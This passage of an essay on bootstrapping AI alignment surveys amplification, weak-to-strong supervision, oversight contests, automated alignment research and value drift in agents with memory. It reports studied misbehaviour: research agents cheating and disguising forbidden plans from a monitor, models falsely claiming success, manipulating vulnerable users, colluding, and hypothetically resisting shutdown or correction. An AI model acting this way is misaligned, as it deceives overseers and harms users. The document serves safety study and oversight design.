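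How the system learns from the amplified overseer also matters a lot. One commenter thought the scheme was safe if each new system imitates the overseer's output, but unsafe if it tries to maximise a reward from the overseer, which brings back Goodhart's law.

The post hopes to limit this with narrow training, in which the overseer judges whether each small step is reasonable instead of waiting for its eventual consequences. One reply suggested rewarding each step by how much better the situation looks to a person afterwards. If V(s) is the person's rating of situation s, the rewards over T steps add up to

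(V(s₁) − V(s₀)) + (V(s₂) − V(s₁)) + … + (V(s_T) − V(s_{T−1})) = V(s_T) − V(s₀).

A commenter pointed out that because the intermediate terms cancel, the system would still be trying to reach whatever final situation people rate highest, which narrow training was supposed to avoid. The reply was that this is fine over short periods. A system that plans an hour ahead has much less opportunity to arrange a misleading result than one that plans a year ahead.

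A more basic objection to ALBA is that "aligned" may have no fixed meaning as a system becomes more capable. A more capable agent could create circumstances in which a concept such as human happiness or human flourishing splits into different meanings, and a round of training would then have no single meaning to preserve.

OpenAI ran the first experiments with iterated amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network. The researchers pretended not to know the direct solution and gave the system only small steps, such as how to join two paths into a longer one. Assembling these steps by hand would have taken exponentially more work as the problems grew, but the system learned to solve the problems directly. This supports the claim that the loop can increase ability. However, the training signal came from an algorithm, with no person involved,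 so the experiments didn't test whether the loop preserves anyone's values.

### Recursive reward modelling

Recursive reward modelling adds AI helpers for the people whose comparisons train a reward model. To train a system that designs water networks for cities, for example, developers would:

1. Break the evaluation into easier jobs, such as estimating costs, checking pressures and looking for pollution risks.
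2. Train a helper for each job by reward modelling, with people judging its work directly.
3. Have people compare whole designs with the helpers' assistance.
4. Train the design system on a reward model of those assisted judgments.
5. Use the design system as a helper in evaluating something harder, such as a plan for a whole region.

This works only if evaluating something is easier than producing it, and if the parts of the evaluation are easier still. The helpers learn to earn high ratings instead of imitating a person, so they can become better than people at their jobs, but they can also learn to produce reports that merely look careful. Each round therefore has to keep the evaluations honest, because the next system will learn from any mistake the helpers pass on.

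### How errors add up over many rounds

A bootstrapping project has to succeed repeatedly. Suppose each round has a 1% chance of introducing a lasting fault, meaning one that later rounds don't remove. If the rounds are independent, the chance that 50 of them all succeed is

0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605,

or about 60%. If people catch nine faults in ten before the next round begins, the risk per round falls to 0.1%, and the chance of overall success rises to 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. To reach 99%, they would have to get the risk per round down to about one in 5,000.

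Assuming independence is optimistic here, mainly because the checks may miss the same faults. Suppose two checks each catch 90% of faults. If they miss faults independently, only one fault in a hundred gets past both, and the project succeeds 99.5% of the time. If they have the same blind spots, the second check adds nothing, and the project succeeds 95% of the time. An overseer who relies on copies of one AI system is probably closer to the second case.

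The risk is also unlikely to stay constant. If it starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point each round as the work gets harder to judge, it reaches 5.9% in the last round, and the chance that all 50 rounds succeed is about 17%. A fault can also make later faults more likely, since the faulty system helps to judge its successor. If Christiano is right that a corrigible system helps people repair near misses, some faults would be temporary, but this wouldn't help with faults that also damage the system's willingness or ability to report them.

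Dependence between rounds doesn't always lower the odds of success. If the only risk is a flaw in the method that would spoil every round, and there is a 1% chance that the flaw exists, the project has a 99% chance of success. However, if the flaw does exist, people couldn't recover by repeating a bad round, because the repeat would contain the same flaw.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

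A fault can pass from one model to the next even if nobody can see it in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a second model on the rest. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%.

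They repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of a set of open questions, while models trained on numbers from a normal teacher almost never did.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. This suggests the numbers had no hidden meaning that models in general could learn. A teacher and student copied from the same model start with the same parameters, so training the student to match the teacher's output on any subject also tends to move its other behaviour toward the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single small training step.

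Inspecting the training data isn't enough to make distillation safe, because the teacher and student are often closely related models. Developers could use a student from a different model family, but they would lose some of the advantage of building each system from the last. Alternatively, they could have people or simple programs write the training data and use the older model only to judge the results.

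### Weak supervisors and strong students

Amplification improves the supervisor. Researchers also hope that a strong system will learn what a weak supervisor meant and ignore the supervisor's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by having small models supervise large ones. The models are now old, but the experiment is still the standard starting point for the subject.

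The researchers trained a small model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do. Their measure, performance gap recovered, is

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score).

The ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60, the student 70 and the ceiling is 80, the PGR is 50%. A student that only copied its supervisor would get 0%.

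On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for being confident, even when it disagreed with the supervisor's labels, raised this to nearly 80%. But when predicting which answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. This was the worst result of the three kinds of task, and it came on the one closest to teaching values, which is what bootstrapping needs to do well.

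In the third task, chess puzzles, students learned much more from a slightly weaker supervisor than from a far weaker one, so Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping. The smallest model labelled examples for a somewhat larger one, which labelled examples for a third, larger still, which then labelled examples for the final student. This worked substantially better than having the smallest model supervise the final student directly, especially for the largest students.

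Some invented scores show why. Suppose the supervisor scores 40, the ceilings for three successively larger models are 50, 60 and 70, and the big jump recovers only 10% of the gap while each small one recovers 40%:

| | Middle model 1 | Middle model 2 | Final model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump | – | – | 43 | 10% |
| Three steps | 44 | 50.4 | 58.2 | 61% |
| Ceiling | 50 | 60 | 70 | 100% |

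The steps help, but the shortfall from the ceiling grows from 6 to 9.6 and then 11.8. If every step kept recovering 40%, the shortfall would level off at 15. But each model supervises the next with labels worse than it could have produced with perfect training, so the gap each student has to close widens. In chess, students recovered a smaller share of wider gaps. If the same happens here, the shortfall might not level off.

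In early experiments, bootstrapping gave only small improvements on the language tasks and none on predicting preferences. Recovery in those tasks didn't fall as the gap between the models grew, so there was little for smaller steps to correct. How much bootstrapping helps therefore depends on the task, and the chess results aren't a good guide to how well it would work for learning values.

The students also copied some of their supervisors' errors. When the task was predicting preferences, a student with a much weaker supervisor often improved at first and then got worse as training continued. Larger students copied fewer of the errors, which is encouraging, but the supervisors in these experiments were small models. Human mistakes may be easier for a future system to imitate than a small model's, because it will have been trained on an enormous amount of text about them. Burns and colleagues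 raise this problem and add that pretraining text already contains examples of people doing these tasks well, while a superhuman system's knowledge may be harder to draw out.

### Repeated self-alignment

In self-alignment, a model writes much of its own training data. It uses a few good examples or written principles to answer new questions, then trains on its answers until it behaves the same way without them in the prompt. Wang and colleagues (2024) asked in *Step-On-Feet Tuning* whether a model could repeat this process without deteriorating. Repeated rounds worked better than a single one, provided the examples in the prompts stayed varied. Training on easier questions before harder ones improved the results further.

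This is evidence that a few rounds needn't cause rapid decline. It is weaker evidence about lasting faults in the model's values, because people supplied the principles, the model stayed the same size, and ordinary benchmarks measured the outcome. A model could become steadily more helpful on these tests while growing more confident in a misreading of one principle.

### The odds that an overseer wins

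In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treated oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system that tries to get past it. They rated both sides using Elo, the system used to rank chess players, in four games: a debate, the social deception game Mafia, hiding a backdoor in code, and persuading an overseer to approve a flawed war plan. When the system's general ability was 400 Elo points above the overseer's, the overseer won about 52% of the debates but only 9% to 14% of the other games.

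They also modelled a chain in which each trusted system oversees the next. Elo's formula shows when smaller steps help. If the overseer's task gives it an advantage of B points, its chance of winning against a system that is d points stronger is

1 / (1 + 10^((d − B)/400)).

With B = 800, an overseer facing a single 400-point gap has a 91% chance of winning. If the gap is split into four steps of 100 points, the overseer has a 98.3% chance at each step and a 93% chance of winning all four, so the smaller steps help a little. With B = 0, the overseer has a 9% chance of winning the single step. It has a 36% chance at each of the four smaller steps, and a less than 2% chance of winning them all. Gradual steps therefore help only if the overseer already has a large advantage at each one. The most useful research may be on giving overseers that advantage, for example with better tools for reading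 a system's internal states.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

Besides helping people judge a system, AI systems could do the research needed to align their successors. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) studied whether language models could help align themselves, using agents that worked on weak-to-strong supervision. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested the approach on ten known problems, including deception, flattery, prompt injection, power seeking and leaking private information.

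For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small open model. A run went as follows:

1. Four other agents surveyed earlier research.
2. Each research agent proposed a method and wrote a short paper explaining it, before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also based on Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected forbidden methods. An agent couldn't use test data or copy answers from a stronger model.
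4. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. A separate program scored the model on three to five safety tests, and the agents shared the result.
6. The agents repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

Each test score measured what share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the new model closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any score is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing only part of the problem. Scores of 80%, 80% and 0%, for example, have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. The evaluation also disqualified models that had become clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

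The best methods improved results on all ten problems, including on a test the agents never saw. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the retrained models did better than the originals in almost every comparison.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents found better methods for all seven problems the humans attempted, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the human researchers closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

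Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct contest. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The highest of many noisy scores also tends to overstate how good the method is. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score would be about 5 points too high.

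The experiment closest to bootstrapping used a slightly weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an audit covering all ten problems, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72%.

A few thousand examples nearly matched the results of a much larger effort, at least on this measure. But the agent had been optimising its data for the same kind of audit, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the two models were very close in general capability, with Sonnet 5 scoring 156 on one index and the early Opus 158. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether such gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a model would go through as it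 grew.

A monitor that read all 1,601 of the agents' attempts afterwards found cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others imitated the format of the tests or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of this affected the reported methods, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. The monitor was also another copy of the same model, so it may have missed some cheating.

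### What people still have to contribute

Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, so Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need such guidance. *Aligning Autoresearch* (late October 2026) seems to contradict this. It studied people and agents designing benchmarks together and found that people still mattered a great deal, particularly in coming up with ideas.

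These findings are compatible if the difference lies in who defines success. In the August study, people had chosen the problems and tests before the agents began, while in the October study the task was to design a test. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) makes a similar distinction, arguing that AI systems can take over tasks with an easily checked score, even if nobody fully trusts the systems, but that people still have to decide which scores matter and why.

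Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes three kinds of work: running experiments, working out what alignment should aim for, and making a particular system more aligned. He thinks hidden misalignment in the automated researchers could do different amounts of damage in each. The August study mostly covers the first and third kinds. The second, conceptual kind may matter most for bootstrapping, because a later system will have abilities and faults that nobody has yet written a test for.

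*Aligning Autoresearch* also tested whether research agents can find the cheating in a piece of work, as an overseer would want them to, and concluded that current agents aren't good enough at it. Christiano has become more worried. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says he thinks current training produces models that aim for high scores, and that penalising them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He doesn't think any of the proposed fixes is reliable yet.

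### Convincing research that is wrong

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated research could fail even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps people estimate whether the next one is secretly pursuing its own goals. If the estimate is good enough, people deploy the new agents, which then help assess their successors.

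Some of this work is easy to check, such as whether a program runs. Other parts need judgement, and people's judgement may be consistently wrong. For example, somebody has to decide how much an honesty test on a small model reveals about a much more capable one. Human researchers make mistakes here too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI system's mistakes to be harder to find:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't.
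- AI systems make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a secret test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model taking it.
- Agents with the same parameters and training data tend to be wrong together.
- Agents produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.
- Some arguments about very capable systems may be impossible for people to follow.

Current models already overstate their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of attempts. People can catch these cases because they know the tasks are impossible, but for an unsolved alignment problem they have no known answer to check a model's work against.

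Even correct research can lead to a wrong conclusion. In one of their examples, ten papers each provide evidence that the next system is safe, but all depend on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose there is at first a 50% chance that the system is dangerous, and each paper triples the odds that it is safe. If the papers were independent, the chance of danger would fall to about one in 59,000. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence, the chance of danger is about one in 20, and another hundred papers based on the theory would barely change it.

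The August study contains a small sign of this problem. Agents working on the same failure tended to settle on one kind of method from the main published research. For flattery, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own unflattering answers, and for power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues could push agents towards more original methods by rejecting familiar ones. In the conversation tests, this gave a much better result for power seeking but a worse one for flattery.

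Chen and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They chose problems with existing tests partly because Bowkis and colleagues had argued that research without clear tests is dangerous to automate. They also say their agents can't fix unknown or rare failures, since the agents would have no score to improve. The two papers therefore disagree less about today's agents than their titles suggest. It remains unclear how much of the work on a new, more capable system would resemble the ten problems.

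Bowkis and colleagues don't think alignment can rely on later experiments to expose earlier mistakes, as most sciences do, because people might discover a mistake only after deploying a dangerous system. They see two ways to make agents better at work that people can't check directly. One is to train them on related tasks with known answers, such as predicting the results of finished experiments, and hope that the skill carries over. But if an honesty test is poor, an agent that learns to predict its results has learned about the test rather than about honesty.

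The other is to break the work into parts that people can judge, as iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling do. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some parts will still need difficult judgement, such as how relevant one experiment is. They also say that existing methods have no good way to recombine the parts when their uncertainties are connected. In the example of the ten papers, people could check every paper correctly and still reach the wrong total.

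They suggest practising on problems where somebody knows the answer. Non-experts could use AI help to judge work that an expert can grade, or agents could continue research projects whose results came out after the agents' training data ended. They also propose having one team hide errors in a body of research while another team, working with AI systems, tries to find them. The share of errors that the second team missed would replace the earlier calculation's assumption that one fault in ten is missed, though it would cover only the kinds of error that the first team thought to plant.

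## Correcting a system that keeps learning in use

Even if an overseer judges a system accurately, the judgment applies only to the system as it was at the time. If the system keeps learning while in use, its values may keep changing, so people have to correct it without shutting it down permanently.

### What can change after release

A language model's weights, or parameters, normally stay fixed between releases. An agent built on the model can still change, because it may also have memories and tools. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, expects developers to give agents more memory for economic reasons. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), he compares an agent without memory to an office worker with severe amnesia, who can follow written instructions but will never learn which two fields people tend to mix up.

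The simplest kind of memory is stored text. The agent saves notes about past tasks, and a program puts the relevant ones into its prompt. By April 2025, ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations, and commenters on Herd's post inferred from its behaviour that it was probably retrieving text. Their evidence was that it either had a detail from another session or didn't, whereas training on the conversations would probably have produced vaguer recall.

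An agent can also write a small program for one task and keep it as a tool, or rewrite the instructions that divide a job into steps. Changing the weights takes further training, which developers usually do centrally. By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2025). One of Herd's commenters thought separate weights for each user would be too expensive, because OpenAI could no longer send each request to whichever machine was idle. However, the start-up Engram is trying to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*.

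These changes differ in how easily people can read and reverse them:

| What changes | What people can inspect | How they can correct it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored memories | The text of each memory | Delete or rewrite entries, or restore an earlier copy | Conclusions the agent drew from a deleted entry and saved elsewhere |
| Tools and instructions | The code and the wording | Repair them, or restore an earlier version | Copies that other agents have taken |
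| Weights | Behaviour, and partial readings of internal states | Train further, or restore earlier weights | Side effects of the new training |

### How a memory can change what a value means

People may read an agent's saved memory without seeing how it will change the agent's behavior. Herd argues that a new belief can change how an agent applies its values even if the values stay the same. Suppose developers train an agent to be helpful and honest to people, and after a long conversation it saves the note "LLM agents are a type of person". It may then start weighing other agents' interests against its user's. Herd compares this to a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian.

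He would like to stop agents from learning beliefs like this, but doubts that anyone can separate them neatly from useful ones. Like Soares, he expects an agent that reflects on its values to settle conflicts between them in ways that are hard to predict, and memory would make the result last. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* adds that long-term memories could turn an AI that schemes only occasionally into a consistent schemer.

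When Herd wrote, he had little evidence beyond anecdotes, such as chat sessions in which a model claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive. He said he hadn't examined these closely, and he suggested testing agents with memory in simple text worlds. Other researchers published experiments on agents with memory later that year.

### Agents that learn the wrong lesson

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents that improved themselves in several ways. In one experiment, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on ordinary software problems and saved the strategies it learned. The researchers then asked it for harmful programs. The agent's refusal rate fell from 99.4% without the saved strategies to 54.4% with them, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining 25% were neither refused nor successful,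 so the drop in refusals overstates the increase in harm.

In a second experiment, researchers gave agents records of past actions in sales, customer service, medicine or finance, along with the ratings those actions had received. The agents often repeated whatever had earned high ratings, even when it was clearly wrong for the new case. One medical agent told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Across seven leading models, the agents acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average, but never did so without the records. The researchers wrote the records, so the figure measures how strongly misleading records can affect an agent, not how often an agent would accumulate them.

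They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service, testing the agent on ten questions after every ten rounds. It stayed safe until round 50, then did much worse at round 60. Between those two tests, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings.

Changing the weights had a more gradual effect. When Shao and colleagues let models invent programming tasks and train on them for 200 steps, the models' safety declined throughout training. An agent trained to use a computer also no longer reliably avoided phishing sites.

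Self-written tools caused trouble because the agents reused them in situations the tools weren't designed for. For example, an agent might write a tool for unpacking archive files and later use it on an archive built to overwrite system files. In 25 tests of this kind, eight models behaved unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. Some failures came from a flaw in the tool, and others came from the agent skipping a necessary check when using a sound tool.

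Even a harmless-looking change to the instructions could make the system less safe. An automatic search for a better way to organise coding work selected a process of writing three answers and combining them into one. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the combining step favoured detailed answers, including detailed harmful ones.

The researchers tried simple corrections. They told agents to treat memories as references and not as rules, and told the combining step to pay attention to safety. Both helped, but neither restored the original behaviour:

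| What the agent had acquired | Measure | Before | After | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding strategies | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Misleading records of past ratings | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| New instructions for coding work | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Retraining didn't fully fix altered weights either. A short round of safety training raised one self-trained model's score on a safety test from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its original score.

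### When experience wears down training

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, asked whether experience could undo a habit that developers had deliberately trained. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use a coding tool for mathematics. In their test, using the tool cost 0.7 points and reasoning without it cost 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool's extra cost of 0.5 is therefore worth paying on an easy problem only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than

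0.5 / 1.2 = 42 percentage points.

On a hard problem, the tool has to raise the chance by only 0.5 / 5 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. An agent that meets only easy problems will correctly learn to avoid the tool on them, but that lesson will be wrong for hard problems.

The agents made this mistake. After five rounds of easy problems, one trained version's tool use on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The accuracy of the version without the extra training fell only from 54.8% to 50.3%, so it ended up more accurate than the trained one. The weights never changed, because the agents learned only from the history in their prompts.

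Using a coding tool has little to do with moral values, so this is limited evidence about them. But an agent could lose other precautions in the same way. If an agent asks a person for help 100 times and the answer is always "yes, go ahead", it could learn that asking is a waste of time, even though its next question may be the most important one.

In another test, Han and colleagues trained eight agents not to collude, then let them choose whether to do so. If enough of them colluded, each colluder's money grew by 20%, and if too few did, each colluder lost 20%. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. An agent can therefore expect to gain by colluding whenever it thinks success is more likely than not, and seeing collusion work once can be enough to persuade the others. In one run where success needed four colluders, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all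 eight in the third.

When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion often almost disappeared. Training also held up well in a bargaining game, where trained agents kept to their assigned roles over six rounds while untrained agents increasingly abandoned theirs. Han and colleagues' results are more mixed than their description of alignment as fragile. Experience weakened the trained behaviour when breaking the rule succeeded and strengthened it when breaking the rule failed. An overseer therefore needs to know what the agent's environment rewards, as well as how its developers trained it.

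### Learning from users' approval

An agent that works with the public gets most of its rewards from the public. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive the users to get better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

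This makes the problem hard to find by sampling. If a reviewer reads conversations with 50 random users, there is a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that none of them is vulnerable. Average satisfaction won't reveal it either, because the manipulated users give good ratings.

A real case came the following year, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made the model much more eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

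In a passage Willison quotes from that statement, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A rating given straight after an answer can't reflect regret that comes later. For example, someone angry with a friend may like an answer that takes their side, but regret it a month later when the two are no longer speaking.

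OpenAI could act quickly because it had made the change centrally and still had the earlier version. The job would have been harder if millions of agents had each learned to flatter their own user and stored the habit in separate memories. OpenAI would have had no single update to withdraw, and restoring the old weights would have left the memories in place.

### Silver and Sutton's era of experience

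Immediate approval is a poor guide to what helps people, so a system could instead learn from what happens afterwards. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who worked on DeepMind's AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, propose this for agents that learn throughout their lives. They argue that if people rate an agent's ideas before trying them, the agent can't discover better ideas that those people fail to recognise. For example, an agent that suggests a cake recipe would learn more from someone who has eaten the cake than from an expert who has only read the recipe.

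They suggest building the reward from measurements of the world and letting the user's feedback adjust how the measurements are combined. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user becomes unhappy, the system changes the weight of each measurement. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a lot of independent learning.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the appeal of this idea and its main weakness. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of daily steps, in thousands, and hours of sleep:

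| Plan | Steps (thousands) | Sleep (hours) | Reward with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Reward with weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhausting training | 20 | 5 | 12.5 | 6.5 |
| Moderate routine | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Step counter on a paint shaker, user sedated | 50 | 10 | 30 | 14 |

With equal weights, the agent prefers exhausting training to the moderate routine. When the tired user complains, the system gives sleep more weight, and the moderate routine then ranks above exhausting training. But the paint shaker ranks above both for any non-negative weights.

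The paint shaker example comes from Steven Byrnes, whose plan for editing a value function appeared earlier. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he agrees that powerful AI will probably learn from experience, but thinks this way of controlling it will fail. Adjusting the weights helps only if some combination of signals is safe to maximise, and he argues that none is. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward doesn't solve the problem, because a capable agent could force or manipulate the user into reporting satisfaction.

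Silver and Sutton think people could correct a bad reward through trial and error. For example, if an agent started making far too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that real-world experiments take time, which may limit how fast an AI can improve itself. They acknowledge that people would have fewer chances to intervene when an agent acts independently for long periods, that its thinking may be harder to interpret, and that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

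Byrnes accepts that trial and error works for now, but he expects it to fail once an agent can plan well enough to treat being switched off as an obstacle and to behave well until people can no longer stop it.

Its learned values could also conflict with any new reward. Byrnes compares this to a person who refuses an addictive drug, and so never experiences its reward, because they don't want to become someone who craves it. An agent might similarly avoid experiences that would change its values, including correction by its users. In *Foom & Doom 2*, his follow-up two months later, Byrnes adds that open-ended learning brings further severe problems.

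He doesn't think today's language models are like this, since they get much of their behaviour from imitating people. He expects an agent trained mainly by reward to be indifferent to people unless its designers find a reward that makes it care, and he says nobody has found one yet. His argument is strongest for agents that can foresee a correction and prevent it. For weaker agents, Silver and Sutton's method could help repair a bad reward, but people would still have to keep the means of correction out of the agent's control, because an agent may also defer less as it becomes more confident about what people want.

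As with iterated amplification, rewarding the agent only for short-term results would reduce the danger, but it would also make the agent worse at the long-term goals Silver and Sutton want it to achieve.

### Signs of drift

Since value drift can happen without anyone retraining the system, people need to keep testing it after release. The experiments suggest several signs to watch for:

- The agent refuses fewer requests from a fixed set of harmful ones.
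- It checks its work or asks for help less often, although its tasks haven't become easier.
- It treats a small group of users differently from the rest.
- It saves rules that connect an action with praise, such as "refunds lead to high ratings".
- Two copies that started out the same now give different answers to the same moral question.

None of these proves that the agent's values have changed. For example, it may ask for help less often because it has learned to do the job. People can check by giving it unfamiliar cases where it should ask for help.

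They should run the tests on a copy of the agent and then discard the copy, so that the working agent can't remember the questions. They should also repeat the tests with the memories removed. If the problem disappears, as it did in Shao and colleagues' experiment with past ratings, the cause is in the memories. If it remains, they can test earlier versions of the tools and weights in the same way. Readings of the agent's internal states may help too, though the labels can go out of date as it learns.

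### How often to compare versions

An overseer could schedule checks by how much the agent has done, as in Yudkowsky's controlled ascent, instead of by how much time has passed. Suppose a customer service agent handles 200 requests a day and, after drifting, wrongly grants refunds in 10% of them. With weekly checks, it could grant 140 wrong refunds before anyone noticed. With a check every 50 requests, it would grant about five. The sudden change in the 100-round simulation also suggests running an extra check after any unusual event that earned a high reward.

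Frequent checks don't help much if each one has too few questions. If an agent now behaves badly in 20% of cases, a test with ten independent questions has an 11% chance of missing it. If it behaves badly in 2% of cases, the same test has an 82% chance of missing it, and people would need about 150 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

The overseer should compare the agent with the version that people originally approved, as well as with its previous version. Suppose the agent's refusal rate falls by one percentage point between checks, and the overseer investigates any fall of more than two points. If each check uses only the previous version, the overseer will never investigate, even though the rate will have fallen by 20 points after 20 checks. The approved version may be worse at the job, so the comparison with it should focus on behaviour that isn't supposed to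 change, such as honesty about mistakes.

### What going back loses

Shao and colleagues recommend recording every change an agent makes to itself in a log that nobody can alter, and keeping earlier versions of the agent. Restoring an earlier version removes the harmful lesson, but also everything useful the agent has learned since. The agent may forget that a customer is allergic to nuts, or bring back a fault that people had already fixed. Its information may also be out of date, so it could give customers last month's prices.

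Restoring an earlier version also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. The refunds have been paid, the emails have been delivered, and other agents may have copied its tools. If its surroundings still reward the same behaviour, the restored version may learn it again. The owners of the refund agent would have to change how they count ratings before putting it back to work.

With stored memories, people can sometimes keep most of what the agent has learned. Suppose it has saved 1,000 memories since the last good version, and one of them is causing the trouble. They can find the bad memory in about ten tests by restoring half the memories, testing the agent, and repeating this on whichever half contains the fault. They then have to delete any summaries or tools that the agent based on that memory, which is much easier if the log records where each one came from.

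The search doesn't work as well if the problem comes from hundreds of memories that each have a small effect. It doesn't work at all on a single set of weights, where the useful and harmful lessons are mixed together. Developers can save the weights after each round of training and find the round in which the behaviour changed, but to undo that round they have to restore the weights from before it and repeat all the later training.

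## Deciding whether to take the next step

Restoring an earlier version of a system can't undo what the newer one has already done, so it is better to refuse a bad capability step than to reverse it. Whoever approves a step should decide what evidence would be enough before seeing any of it. Otherwise they can find a reason to dismiss a disappointing result.

### The evidence to ask for

The approver should ask how the system behaves under the conditions the step will create. Suppose an agent that answers customers' questions is about to get the power to issue refunds. Its record of polite answers is weak evidence of how it will handle refunds, because it has never had the chance to pay the wrong person or hide a mistaken payment. Testers need to give it those chances using fake money. The developers should also write down in advance which faults they expect the new power to expose, so that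 the approver can compare the list with what the tests find.

Testers should also check how the agent responds to correction. They can interrupt it when it has nearly finished a task, withdraw a permission it has been using, or tell it that a habit is wrong and see whether it drops the habit in similar cases. People must also be able to stop it without its cooperation. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI's Control Room system can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of a command. The system is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't have to build a separate off switch for each experiment.

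A system's reasons can change while its behaviour stays the same, so the approver also needs measurements of the system's internals. These should compare the system with the last approved version, and at least one should come from a method that the developers didn't use to train the system or choose between versions. If auditing agents report no faults, the approver should ask how often they find faults that people have planted.

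The developers should put all this into a written argument. Other industries call this a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using them for decisions about developing AI as well as deploying it. The most useful part for an approver is the list of assumptions. For the refund agent, it might look like this:

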